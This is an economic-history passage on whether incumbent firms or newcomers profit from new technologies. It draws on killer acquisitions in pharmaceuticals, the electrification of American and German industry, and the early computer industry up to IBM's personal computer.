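The business historian Alfred Chandler put more weight on organisation than on any single asset. In his account, a technology's lasting leaders are the firms that first build the factories, distribution and management to use it on a large scale, whether or not they invented it. Their profits pay for research, and their experience with one product helps them develop the next. A later entrant has to match all of this at once. Chandler thought leaders usually lost their lead only when they moved into businesses unrelated to what they knew.

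Chandler's most striking figure, quoted by Langlois in *Organizing the Electronic Century*, is that 98 of the 100 largest American industrial companies of 1993 already existed by the early 1930s. Computers, jet aircraft and antibiotics had all arrived in between. But the figure leaves out the large firms of the 1930s that had since failed or shrunk, and founding dates are little help in working out which firms led each new market. Many of the survivors had been newcomers when electricity, cars or modern chemicals were new. Chandler's evidence is therefore much stronger support for the claim that early leaders persist once an industry has formed than for the claim that the previous generation of incumbents wins when a new technology arrives.

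Langlois questioned whether Chandler's account, developed for the age of electricity and steel, fits personal computers and the internet. Companies such as Intel, Microsoft and Cisco were large, but each handled far fewer production steps itself than the old industrial giants had. He traced part of the difference to modular design, in which the parts of a product fit together in standard ways, so specialists can improve one part without redesigning the rest.

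Modular design can favour many separate firms because it lets buyers choose the best version of each part. Suppose a computer has two main parts, and a new version of each is equally likely to be worth 10 more or 10 less than the old one. A buyer who can choose each part separately keeps only the improvements, gaining 5 on average from each part and 10 in total. A buyer who must take both new parts or neither gains only when both are better, which happens a quarter of the time and is worth 20, so the average gain is 5. Langlois also saw how a large firm could have an advantage, because someone still has to make the parts work together, and a large firm that understands the whole product can redesign how they connect.

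In *Technological discontinuities and the challenge for incumbent firms* (2013), a study of cars and gas turbines, Anna Bergek and colleagues argued that other researchers had overestimated newcomers' power to displace established firms. They proposed a process of creative accumulation, in which incumbents keep improving the old technology, acquire the new one and combine the two into better products. Toyota's hybrid car, for example, needed a good petrol engine as well as a battery, a motor and the electronics to coordinate them. A company that had made only batteries would have had to learn how to make most of the car.

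In gas turbines for power stations, the main advance was the combined-cycle plant, which uses a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. General Electric, Westinghouse, Siemens and ABB competed to build larger, more efficient turbines for these plants. No newcomer displaced them as a group, but two of the four firms competing in the early 1990s later left the industry. Westinghouse sold its power generation business to Siemens in 1998. ABB introduced an ambitious design that burned fuel in two stages, but the turbines developed serious faults. ABB sold its business to the French company Alstom, which spent heavily to fix them.

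The study's findings on cars have held up less well. Hybrids use a car company's knowledge of engines, which purely electric cars don't need. The leading sellers of battery-electric cars have since been Tesla, a newcomer founded in 2003, and BYD, a battery maker that entered the industry that year by buying a carmaker. Creative accumulation seems to depend on the new product still needing much of the old knowledge.

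Two industries are too few to show how common this is. Chandy and Tellis identified the firm that first sold each of 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Over the whole period, incumbents and outsiders introduced roughly equal numbers. Small firms and outsiders introduced most of the innovations before the Second World War, but large firms and incumbents introduced most of them after it. One likely reason is that large companies built research laboratories during the twentieth century, much as Chandler described.

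The finding is good evidence against the idea that incumbents hardly ever introduce radical products. It is weaker evidence about who profits, because a firm can introduce a product and still lose the market, as EMI did with the CAT scanner. The outsiders in the count also include established firms entering from other industries, so new firms may have introduced fewer than half of the innovations.

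### Buying the challenger

An incumbent that has neither the skills to innovate nor the assets to hold off a rival may still have enough money to buy the rival. Salant argues that the incumbent pays because it can earn more from the technology than the newcomer can. It may also buy the rival to keep the technology off the market.

In the same example, suppose the newcomer has a project that still needs 55 of development. If it goes ahead, it will earn 60 and so gain 5, and the incumbent's profit will fall from 100 to 40. If the incumbent buys the project and completes it, its profit before the purchase price will be 150 − 55 = 95, which is less than the 100 it earns from the old technology alone. Because of this replacement effect, the incumbent does best to buy the project and shelve it. It would pay up to 60 to do so, and the newcomer would accept anything above 5.

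Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such purchases in the pharmaceutical industry, where they could follow a drug's development before and after a change of owner. They tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. A project overlapped with the buyer's business if it treated the same type of condition, by the same biological mechanism, as a drug the buyer already sold or was developing. After a purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue in development than projects bought by companies with no overlap. The gap was concentrated where few competing drugs existed and where the buyer's patent had years to run, because a buyer has the most profit to protect in those cases.

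Cunningham and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. Buyers might be picking the best of a company's projects and dropping the rest, but the result held for companies with only one drug. Buyers might want the scientists, but only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did went on to file fewer patents. If the overlapping companies' drugs were already failing, those companies would have sold for less, but they did not. The prices of deals for overlapping companies also bunched just below the value at which American law requires companies to notify the competition authorities, while the prices of other deals did not.

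Cunningham and colleagues estimated how common killer acquisitions are by assuming that some overlapping purchases had no chance of further development and that the rest proceeded like any other purchase. Projects without overlap had a 17.5 percent chance of a development step each year, compared with 13.4 percent for overlapping ones. Under that assumption, the gap implies that 23.4 percent of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions. Overlapping projects made up 22.7 percent of those acquired, so killer acquisitions accounted for about 5.3 percent of all acquisitions, or 46 a year. A different comparison group raises the estimate to 7.4 percent. Both estimates are lower bounds, because the method counts only projects that stop completely, but ending the rival project still seems to be the purpose of a small minority of purchases.

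Barnett (2024) thinks the case against such purchases is weak because the evidence comes from a small part of one industry and from theoretical models of another. He argues that the prospect of a sale encourages investors to back start-ups. In the example, a founder who could gain only 5 by competing might sell for much more, which makes more companies worth starting. Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2024), in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, trace this "entry-for-buyout" argument back to 1988. They agree that a blanket ban on buying start-ups would be a mistake, but they call the argument incomplete.

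The argument works only if the founder receives a good part of the gain. If the incumbent bargains hard and pays barely more than 5, the prospect of a sale encourages almost nobody. Cunningham and colleagues add that this prospect may encourage the wrong projects, because a founder who hopes to sell has a reason to develop a close copy of an incumbent's drug instead of something new.

Customer behaviour can also undermine the argument. *Kill Zone* considers digital platforms, which become more useful as more people join and are inconvenient to leave. People who expect the dominant platform to buy a promising newcomer have less reason to switch to it early. The newcomer then attracts fewer users and is worth less, so investors may decline to fund it. Changes in venture capital investment after large purchases by Facebook and Google suggest this happens in practice. The University of Lausanne's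 *Is it time to rethink Big Tech's acquisition model?* describes a model in which acquisitions in general encourage new firms, but purchases by the largest technology companies may deter them.

Fons-Rosen, Roldan-Blanco and Schmitz (2024), in *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth*, used a model of the American economy to estimate the net effect of these acquisitions. According to a summary in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*, acquisitions lead people to found more start-ups, but incumbents do less innovation of their own and a smaller share of start-up ideas reaches the market. The harm is only slightly larger than the benefit, so modest changes in the assumptions could reverse the result. Teh and Wang, in *Startup acquisitions and merger policy*, question both the harm and the benefit, arguing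 that killer acquisitions are probably rarer than many believe and that easier sales do not always lead start-ups to invest more.

This debate is mostly about whether acquisitions are good for innovation, which is a separate question from who captures the gains. Incumbents can keep their lead even when the market for start-ups is thriving. In the example, the founders and their investors receive between 5 and 60, depending on the price. At any price in that range, the incumbent gets control of the technology and decides whether anyone will use it.

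## Who gained from electrification?

Electric light threatened the incumbent gas companies. They had money, customers and pipes under the main streets, but none of them became a leading maker of electrical equipment. Some later did well selling electricity, mostly by buying companies that already sold it. The outcome was different again for factories that used electric power, so the answer depends on whether one looks at equipment makers, power suppliers or users.

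### The equipment makers

By 1890 three companies of roughly equal size led American electrical manufacturing. Edison General Electric and Thomson-Houston had grown from start-ups. Westinghouse Electric was founded in 1886, but George Westinghouse was already rich from his railway air brake, so his company was closer to an established firm entering a new industry.

Established investors backed Edison from the beginning. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, lists the president of Western Union, the telegraph company, and a partner of the banker J. P. Morgan among the backers of his 1878 lighting company. They paid for work on the lamp but declined to pay for factories, so Edison and a few associates financed those themselves. Edison calculated what electric light would have to cost to compete with gas, its main rival, and derived the specifications of each lamp from that figure: about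 100 volts and 1 ampere, which required a 100-ohm filament.

No telegraph company led the American electrical industry, but much of the industry's knowledge came from telegraphy. Edison had learned about electricity as a travelling telegraph operator. In *Did the Telegraph Lead Electrification?*, the economic historian Ross Thomson studied a sample of 5,300 patents issued to 250 telegraph inventors between 1836 and 1929. He concluded that the telegraph industry's people, knowledge and networks were essential to later electrical inventions. Science mattered too. Among 212 major electrical inventors, a growing share of the learning took place off the job, through study, scientific societies and publications.

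Edison's companies soon had a technology of their own to defend. They sold direct current, which at the time could economically reach only customers less than five miles from the power station. Alternating current could travel tens of miles because a transformer easily raises its voltage. At ten times the voltage, a wire delivers the same power with a tenth of the current. The energy lost in the wire falls with the square of the current, so a much thinner copper wire will do. European engineers had built practical transformers by the mid-1880s. Westinghouse licensed their work, and his alternating-current systems were competing with Edison's by 1887.

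Edison's side reacted much as an incumbent might. It sent prospective customers a booklet about deaths from high voltage, and it let an option on a European transformer patent lapse. But Wise judges the contest of the 1880s roughly a draw, because direct current was better for dense cities and for running motors. The more serious mistake was how Edison organised research. He charged his factory in Schenectady, New York, an annual fee for his laboratory's services and discouraged the factory from doing its own research, while he turned to sound recording and iron mining.

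Thomson-Houston relied less on original invention. Its president, Charles Coffin, a former shoe manufacturer, bought small companies with good technology and kept their engineers. The company began buying these challengers less than ten years after it entered the industry, and Infoplease's *Coffin, Charles Albert* lists seven acquisitions between 1888 and 1891.

### The merger of 1892

In 1892 Thomson-Houston and Edison General Electric merged to form General Electric (GE). The deal valued each company at about $15 million, and new shares and bonds brought the total to $47 million. Thomson-Houston's managers took six of the seven top posts.

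GE's official history attributed the merger to the fit between the two companies' product lines, and one of GE's patent lawyers attributed it to the patents each company could use to block the other. Wise finds neither explanation convincing, because each company already offered nearly a full range of products, and they could have shared patents without merging, as GE and Westinghouse did a few years later. Economies of scale don't explain the merger either, because each company was already large enough to exploit them. He concludes that the financiers wanted to stop a price war. Edison General Electric's report for 1891 supports his conclusion, since it blamed lower profits on falling prices and increased competition.

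The lawyer Louis Brandeis, in *Other People's Money And How The Bankers Use It*, also traced Morgan's position in the industry to combining companies rather than starting them. He estimated that the merged firm, GE, held about half of all American electrical patents and more than half of the valuable ones. Those shares may overstate GE's hold on the market. Katznelson and Howells dispute the view that Edison's lamp patent gave GE a dominant position in lamps, arguing that rivals invented around it.

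Morgan had won control of Edison's business with relatively little cash. In 1889 the railway financier Henry Villard combined Edison's companies with the help of more than $2 million from German investors, mainly Deutsche Bank. Morgan's bank put in less, but it exchanged its old Edison shares on very favourable terms and bought more shares when Villard ran short of money.

The bankers' largest gain came a year after the merger. Thomson-Houston had guaranteed bonds that its customers issued to pay for equipment. When a depression struck in 1893, the customers stopped paying, and GE owed about $10 million with only $1.3 million in cash. Investors led by Morgan rescued GE by buying utility bonds that it could not sell elsewhere. Once the economy recovered, those bonds were worth three times what the investors had paid. About two thirds of the workers at Schenectady lost their jobs.

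Edison did well from the reorganisation of 1889–90, which brought him more than $1 million in cash and shares, plus $62,500 a year for half of his laboratory's time. He had no say in the merger with Thomson-Houston that followed, and had written in 1889 that there was no sound business reason for it. According to the reference entry *General Electric Company*, he attended one board meeting, sold all his shares in 1894 and kept collecting patent royalties. The panic had cut the share price from $120 to about $31 by August 1893, so he sold after the fall and before GE's best years.

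Coffin spent the next decade freeing GE from its bankers. The company paid no dividends for most of the 1890s and built up a cash reserve. GE came through the next panic, in 1907, safely, but Westinghouse went into receivership and George Westinghouse lost control to his creditors. Wise dates the independence of GE's managers from that year. Brandeis, writing shortly before the First World War, still described Morgan's bank as dominant, and pointed out that one of its partners had sat on Westinghouse's board since 1909. Both could be right, because a bank with influence at two companies can discourage them from competing without managing either.

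By 1912 GE had more than 60,000 employees and was the largest electrical manufacturer in the world. Independent inventors had fewer opportunities in the industry as it grew. Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?* describes how Elmer Sperry, who held more than 350 patents, entered new fields such as electric streetcars and left each after about five years, when large corporations had assigned their own staff to its problems.

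### Siemens and AEG

In Germany, a telegraph company did become a leader in electric power. Werner Siemens and Johann Georg Halske founded Siemens & Halske in 1847 to make telegraph equipment, and Siemens helped develop the modern generator in the 1860s. The outcome probably differed from that in the United States because Siemens & Halske designed and built electrical equipment, whereas Western Union mainly ran a network. The German firm therefore had more of the skills needed to make generators and motors.

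AEG was the newcomer. The engineer Emil Rathenau obtained rights to Edison's patents and founded the company in 1883 under Edison's name. At first he needed Siemens's cooperation, and their agreement left Siemens to make the heavy machinery while Rathenau's company made lamps and built power stations. The partners loosened the agreement in 1887, when the company became AEG, and ended it in 1894, after which AEG competed across the whole range. In 1903 AEG absorbed the German affiliate of Thomson-Houston, and Siemens combined its power business with that of another rival, Schuckert. AEG and the older firm, Siemens, now led the German industry.

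German newcomers could also find investors. In *The Berlin Stock Exchange in Imperial Germany*, Lehmann-Hasemeyer and Streb (2016) studied 474 companies that listed shares in Berlin between 1892 and 1913. They found that innovative firms relied on the exchange more than other firms, and that patenting increased after a listing. German banks had been reluctant to finance new firms in industries such as electrical engineering, so the stock market gave those firms another way to finance their growth.

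### Insull and the economics of load

Samuel Insull, who had been Edison's secretary, turned down one of GE's top posts in 1892 to run a small electricity company in Chicago. He saw that the cost of power depended heavily on when people used it. Storing electricity was expensive, so a company needed enough generators for its busiest hour, and they stood partly idle the rest of the time.

Suppose generators that can supply 1,000 kilowatts cost $50,000 a year in interest and depreciation. If customers use electricity mainly for light in the evening, and average demand is only 200 kilowatts, that cost is 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour sold. If factories and streetcars use power at other times and raise average demand to 500 kilowatts without raising the peak, the cost falls to 1.1 cents. Engineers call the ratio of average to peak demand the load factor. In this example, it rises from 20 to 50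 percent.

Insull therefore charged customers partly for their peak demand and partly for the energy they used. He offered low prices to street railways and factories, many of which had their own generators. The extra demand justified bigger machines, which produced power more cheaply. In 1903 he installed a 5,000-kilowatt steam turbine, far larger than any GE had built before.

These economics favoured a single supplier in each city, and Insull bought up his competitors. Chicago politicians created a rival franchise in 1897, apparently expecting him to pay a high price for it. But Insull already held exclusive rights to buy the main manufacturers' equipment in the city, so the franchise was of little use to anyone else, and he bought it cheaply. The equipment rights were complementary assets in Teece's sense, and Insull, a newcomer, had secured them first.

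### What became of the gas companies

Gas companies lost the lighting market slowly. The gas mantle, a fabric hood that glows brightly in a flame, produced several times as much light from the same amount of gas and kept gas lamps competitive into the early twentieth century. Meanwhile, the companies found new business in cooking and heating, which their existing pipes could supply equally well. Mergenthaler's typefaces similarly remained useful after its metal-casting machines became obsolete.

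Some gas companies also entered the electricity business by buying electric companies. Consolidated Gas of New York took control of the city's Edison company around 1900 and renamed itself Consolidated Edison in 1936. Its shareholders thus owned the successor to Edison's first large power station, although how much they gained depended on the price they paid. In Chicago, the electricity business took over gas instead, and Insull became chairman of the city's main gas company in 1913.

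### Regulation and the holding companies

Insull began arguing in 1898 that states should regulate electricity companies. A state commission would set prices that allowed a reasonable profit, and in return the company would have a monopoly in its territory and no longer depend on city politicians. New York and Wisconsin gave commissions this power in 1907, and most other states followed.

Customers shared in the gains. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that the prices charged by state-regulated utilities fell substantially in real terms from about 1914. It also argues that escaping municipal regulation helped the industry attract capital and build large regional networks.

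Much of that capital came through holding companies, which owned shares in many local utilities. They could borrow more cheaply than a small utility and supply it with expert engineers. They could also charge the utility fees for these services. State commissions found those fees hard to police, so limiting a utility's profit did not always limit the holding company's profit.

Holding companies gave a few people control over enormous assets. Suppose every company in a chain raises three quarters of its money from bonds and non-voting shares, and the rest from voting shares. An electricity company with $1,000 million of assets has $250 million of voting shares, and about half of those, or $125 million, is enough to control it. If a holding company raises that $125 million in the same way and buys the shares, controlling the holding company costs about $16 million. Adding a second holding company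 on top lowers the cost of controlling the whole chain to about $2 million.

This chain of holding companies magnifies both profits and losses. If the electricity company earns 6 percent on its assets, the investors at the top earn 69 percent on their money. If the electricity company's earnings fall by a quarter, it can still pay its bondholders and non-voting shareholders in full, but the first holding company cannot fully pay its own, and the second receives nothing.

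GE also took part in this business through its subsidiary Electric Bond and Share. From 1905 the subsidiary bought shares in small utilities, which gave the utilities cash for equipment, and sold investors securities backed by a mixture of those shares. Wise calls the subsidiary a significant and probably illegal advantage in selling GE's equipment. In the mid-1920s GE distributed its stake in the subsidiary to its own shareholders.

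Insull's main holding company collapsed in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Holding companies had to register with the federal securities regulator, and most had to sell businesses until they owned a single connected system. The act also banned long chains in which one holding company owned another.

### Factories and the long delay

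In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a system of overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and repairing one section could stop the whole plant. Many factories began to electrify by adding motors to this system. In "group drive", which was common before the 1920s, each motor turned a short shaft that served several machines. Factories later moved to "unit drive", with a separate motor for every machine.

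The historian Warren Devine showed in 1983 that cheaper energy was only a small part of the benefit, since energy made up 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. With unit drive, a company could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant without doubling back. Buildings could have one storey and lighter walls because they no longer had to support heavy shafts. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping its neighbours.

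Paul David made the slow arrival of these benefits famous in 1990 by comparing the electric generator with the computer. He and Wright attribute the delay largely to sunk capital in old factories that were still usable. The full benefits required a new or thoroughly redesigned factory, and many firms didn't build one until the investment boom of the 1920s.

According to David and Wright, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent over the same decade. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Electricity is one candidate, but David and Wright also give some of the credit to better hiring and management, which expensive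 labour encouraged. After mass immigration from Europe ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier.

National figures cannot separate established factories from new ones, but Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, did so using state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent by 1926. Following the same mills over time, he found that electrifying raised output per worker by about 10 percent compared with mills that did not electrify, so incumbents could gain from electricity. But mills that relied entirely on electricity were about 11 percent more productive than those without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water had no clear advantage. This last comparison is between different mills, so better management may explain part of the difference.

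Newcomers moved to electricity sooner. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, 117 used it from the start. Three of the other 19 had bought an old factory, and five were in towns with no electrified mill. Established mills with steam engines switched sooner than those with water wheels, which were already very cheap to run. Larger mills also switched sooner, probably because they could spread the cost over more output. In other industries, corporations were much more likely to use electricity than partnerships or sole owners, but most of that gap disappears among factories in the same industry with similar amounts of capital.

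The effect of old equipment was also visible across regions. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older. Southern mills also paid lower wages, so electricity was only one reason that cotton manufacturing moved south.

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, doubt that redesigning factories was the main obstacle to productivity gains. Using census data on industries in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940, they compared industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little. The productivity gap between the two grew faster in counties near a hydroelectric plant, where power was cheap, and the effect appeared quickly. Being within 70 kilometres of a plant raised productivity in an industry that needed more power by 4 percent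 relative to one that needed less by 1900, and by about 11 percent by 1920. When they compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long delay in productivity gains.

They argue that most factories waited because cheap power had not reached them. Damron's results partly support this, since factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify. But even within one state and industry, North Carolina's new mills chose electricity while many established ones kept their steam engines and water wheels. The lack of cheap power and the equipment factories already had both seem to have slowed electrification, but only the existing equipment gave newcomers an advantage.

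Cheap power increased competition in only some markets. Fiszbein and colleagues divided their local industries by average firm size in 1890. Where firms had been small, access to cheap power increased output, employment and the number of firms. Where firms had been large, productivity rose but employment did not, and the number of firms fell. They suspect that large firms kept more of the savings as profit instead of cutting prices, but they could not test this directly because the census recorded the value of output, not the quantity. It is also unclear from the falling number of firms whether the survivors were the original incumbents.

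### Who held power in 1930?

The leading electrical equipment makers of the 1890s still led in 1930. GE and Westinghouse dominated the United States, and Siemens and AEG dominated Germany. Patents helped the American firms at first, but the original patents had long expired by 1930. Large factories, research laboratories and close ties with utilities were harder to replicate. GE also protected its most profitable product, the light bulb, by methods of doubtful legality. It settled a federal antitrust case in 1911, but according to Wise, it later made agreements with Corning Glass that effectively gave it control over low-cost bulb making.

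GE was less successful in radio. Its lead in an earlier electrical market did not guarantee control of this one, even though it had some of the world's best radio technology in 1919. RCA, which GE had created that year, took over the manufacture of radios around 1930. Wilbur Rice, GE's former president, complained in 1929 that the company was surrendering some $60 million of business.

By 1932 the holding companies in power supply were at their peak, and eight of them controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned industry. Their power rested on finance and on gaps between state regulators' jurisdictions, and the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 removed much of that power. The local monopolies they owned lasted far longer, because a second set of wires was still wasteful whoever owned the first. Insull's Chicago company, Commonwealth Edison, and New York's Consolidated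 Edison still deliver electricity in their cities.

Factory owners gained no comparable power from electricity, because their competitors could buy the same motors and, once the grid reached them, the same current. Even the best factory designs spread quickly. Ford, for example, developed its moving assembly line at the Highland Park plant, which used both group and unit drive, and then explained the engineering to other manufacturers.

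## Who gained from computers?

General Electric and RCA, the leaders in electrical equipment and radio, entered the computer business in the 1950s and had left it by 1971, beaten by IBM, a maker of office machines. But newcomers such as Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Intel and Microsoft then built parts of the industry that IBM did not control. Whether incumbents or newcomers gained from computers therefore depends on the decade and on whether one looks at whole machines, chips or software.

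### From punched cards to mainframes

Before the Second World War, IBM made machines that sorted and added up information on punched cards, which large organisations used for jobs such as payrolls. The Computer History Museum's *Remington Rand Unit Record Equipment advertisement* notes that IBM nearly always leased these machines for a monthly fee that included maintenance, while other companies offered theirs for sale. An IBM salesman could raise his income by finding new customers or more work for the machines at existing ones. *IBM and its Imitators* (Usselman, 1993) argues that this gave IBM close knowledge of its customers' paperwork. Its factory in Endicott, New York, had long experience in combining machines to suit those customers.

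The first computers required the same abilities. A supplier had to connect the processor to printers and storage, fit the system to each customer's work, and keep it running. Vacuum tubes replaced electromechanical relays, but selling, assembly and servicing changed much less. The American government, the main early customer, supported the industry mostly by buying computers rather than by paying for research. This rewarded firms that could deliver. When the Air Force needed 23 pairs of computers for an air defence network called SAGE, it chose IBM because the company had experience in assembly and service.

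IBM could sell computers without losing most of its profit from punched-card machines. The replacement effect might have held it back, because a new computer could displace machines that were earning rent. But demand was growing so quickly that IBM could lease a returned machine to another customer, often abroad. Customers who could calculate faster also took on new tasks and spent more on printers.

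Other punched-card companies had similar customers to IBM's but did much worse. Remington Rand was ahead at first. It bought the company that designed the Univac, the first standard commercial computer in the United States, and delivered one to the Census Bureau in 1951. It also bought Engineering Research Associates, whose engineers had little contact with users, according to a history that Usselman quotes. IBM shared staff and technology between its scientific and business computers, and had most of the American market by the mid-1950s. British Tabulating Machines had made and leased IBM's designs under licence, but its production engineering was weaker than IBM's, and Britain's defence budget was much smaller than America's.

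Mervin Kelly, a former research director of AT&T's Bell Labs, warned IBM that companies with their own electronic components, such as GE and RCA, would eventually dominate the industry. Usselman suggests that GE and RCA failed because they had little experience selling complex products to business people who were not engineers. He calls this explanation speculative because he knew of no detailed study of computer production at either company.

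By the early 1960s IBM was selling several lines of computer that could not run each other's programs. This was becoming expensive, because software's share of a system's value had risen from 8 percent to about 40 percent, by an estimate Langlois cites. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of large and small computers that all ran the same programs. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) reports that every manager of an existing computer line opposed it. System/360 let customers keep their programs when they moved to a bigger IBM machine, whereas moving to a competitor's machine usually meant rewriting them.

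### The antitrust suit and the price of software

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. At the time, IBM included software, training and technical help in the price of its equipment. That June it announced that it would charge separately for much of this, and it cut equipment prices by 3 percent. IBM's managers had other reasons to consider the change, including the rising cost of writing software, but the suit gave them a reason to hurry.

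Separate pricing made it easier for other companies to sell software. Suppose IBM includes an accounting program with its computer, and an independent company offers a better one for $10,000. A customer will buy the independent program only if it is worth $10,000 more than IBM's. If IBM instead charges $8,000 for its own program, the independent one needs to be worth only $2,000 more. It is hard to say how much of the software industry's later growth came from the decision, because some independent software companies already existed and IBM kept including its basic operating software for several years.

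The government dropped its antitrust case against IBM in January 1982, calling it "without merit". IBM still dominated mainframes, the large central computers that businesses used. Competition from machines that had not developed from mainframes, many of them built around chips, eventually weakened the company.

### Transistors and chips

Researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. It could do the work of a vacuum tube with much less space and power. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, wanted transistors for switching calls and expected to benefit if other companies improved them. In 1952 it began to license the patents and teach other firms how to use the technology at symposia. It also had a legal reason to share the technology, since the government had sued it in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment.

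AT&T settled that case in 1956 through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. The company had to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared inventions that built on AT&T's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. They found that the decree produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. AT&T still bought most of its telephone equipment from its own subsidiary, so a newcomer with a better switch had few possible customers. The paper's 2017 draft estimated the overall increase at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

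The decree probably did less for the transistor than for AT&T's other inventions. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that use of the transistor spread dramatically after the licensing and symposia began in 1952, and that a later cut in royalties led to no further increase.

Incumbents could get cheap licences too, and vacuum-tube makers such as RCA contributed many of the transistor improvements of the 1950s. Government agencies tended to give the tube makers the research contracts but bought far more transistors from newer, specialised producers. The tube makers then lost most of their market share when integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one chip, replaced separate transistors.

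The key advance in chip manufacturing came from a newcomer. In 1957 eight researchers left a company run by William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, and started Fairchild's semiconductor business with money from an established camera and instrument firm. One of them, Jean Hoerni, developed a way to build a transistor in layers on a flat surface. His colleague Robert Noyce saw that metal laid over the surface could connect many transistors on one piece of silicon. As transistors shrank, more of them fit on each slice of silicon, and the slice cost only modestly more to process, so each transistor became far cheaper. The number of transistors on a chip rose from 10 to 4,000 within a decade.

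Some of the new leaders were established companies. Texas Instruments had made equipment for oil exploration, and Motorola had made radios. Langlois cites the explanation that semiconductors dominated strategy at these two companies and at Fairchild, while at the old tube makers they were a small part of sales and got less of senior managers' attention. In Japan, where tube makers were smaller and growing quickly, several became successful transistor producers.

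Large Japanese electronics companies later overtook the American chip makers in DRAM, the standard memory chip. American companies had supplied up to 95 percent of the first generation, but the Japanese share of the one-megabit generation, introduced in 1985, reached 96 percent. Intel, which Noyce and another of the eight had founded in 1968, was among the American companies that stopped making DRAM. It also made microprocessors, which put the calculating part of a computer on one chip. Intel had developed its first microprocessor after a Japanese manufacturer ordered a set of calculator chips in 1969 and an engineer proposed a single programmable chip instead.

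### Bypassing a bottleneck

By the 1970s, many of IBM's customers thought its mainframes were too expensive and that it was slow to introduce new technology. Yet no competitor could replace IBM directly. Amdahl and Fujitsu sold machines that ran IBM's software, but IBM still controlled the standard, and nobody made much progress with a different one. In *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, Bresnahan and Yin (2010) call this a bottleneck because everyone depends on a technology whose direction one firm controls.

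Suppose an IBM machine is worth 100 to a business, and rewriting its programs for another make would cost 60. The business will not buy a newcomer's machine that has the same price and is worth 120, because 120 − 60 is less than 100. But a laboratory with no IBM programs will buy the better machine. If sales to laboratories let the newcomer improve its machine by 10 percent a year while IBM improves by 5 percent, the newcomer's machine will be worth 193 after five years and IBM's 128. The business will then gain by switching, because 193 − 60 is more than 128.

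DEC, founded in 1957, followed roughly this path. It sold minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, to scientists and engineers who needed much less help from the manufacturer. In the late 1970s it began selling its VAX machines to smaller businesses and to divisions of large ones that couldn't afford a mainframe. Other newcomers, including Sun Microsystems, sold engineers powerful desktop computers called workstations. Independent software companies wrote business programs for all these machines. An IBM researcher had proposed the relational database, which stores information in linked tables, but Oracle, one of these software companies, sold one before IBM did. By the 1990s large companies were using minicomputers and workstations for work that had once required a mainframe.

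This required buyers whose needs mainframes served badly, enough spending by those buyers to pay for years of improvement, and improved machines that were also useful to IBM's customers. Christensen described a similar path in disk drives, but Bresnahan and Yin's explanation does not require the incumbent to misjudge its market. Many people at IBM correctly forecast that DEC would compete for their customers. IBM responded with the 4300 series, but most buyers chose something else. The series cost less than a mainframe but more than competing minicomputers, and it was only partly compatible with IBM's other machines.

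Their account of how a bottleneck ends rests on one completed case, in which the incumbent, IBM, had plenty of time to profit. IBM was the most profitable company in the world for most of the 1980s. DEC bypassed IBM, but that didn't make it secure, because personal computers later took over much of the minicomputer's work.

### IBM's personal computer

The first buyers of personal computers were hobbyists. The Altair of 1975 had switches and lights instead of a keyboard and screen. Apple's annual sales rose from less than $1 million in 1977 to $983 million in 1983, partly because programs such as the spreadsheet VisiCalc made its machines useful in offices. IBM showed little interest until companies began to buy personal computers in the late 1970s, and then it responded quickly.

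In 1980 IBM's chief executive, Frank Cary, gave a group in Boca Raton, Florida, about a year to produce a personal computer and protected the group from the rest of the company. IBM managers could normally send a dispute up to a central committee, but anyone who objected this time had to travel to headquarters immediately to defend the objection, and for a year nobody did. The group bought most of its parts from outsiders, including Intel's microprocessor. It published the technical details so that others could make software and accessories, and sold the computer through shops such as Sears. It also needed an operating system, the software that runs a computer's basic functions. The owner of the leading one was wary of IBM's reputation for secrecy and control, so the group turned to Microsoft, which bought a similar system from another small company.

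IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981. It had predicted sales of 241,683 over five years, and Langlois reports that it later shipped 250,000 in a single month. By 1984 the personal computer division had revenue of more than $4 billion and would have been the world's third-largest computer company if independent. These figures make it hard to believe the common explanation of what happened next, that IBM was a mainframe company that failed to see the change coming.

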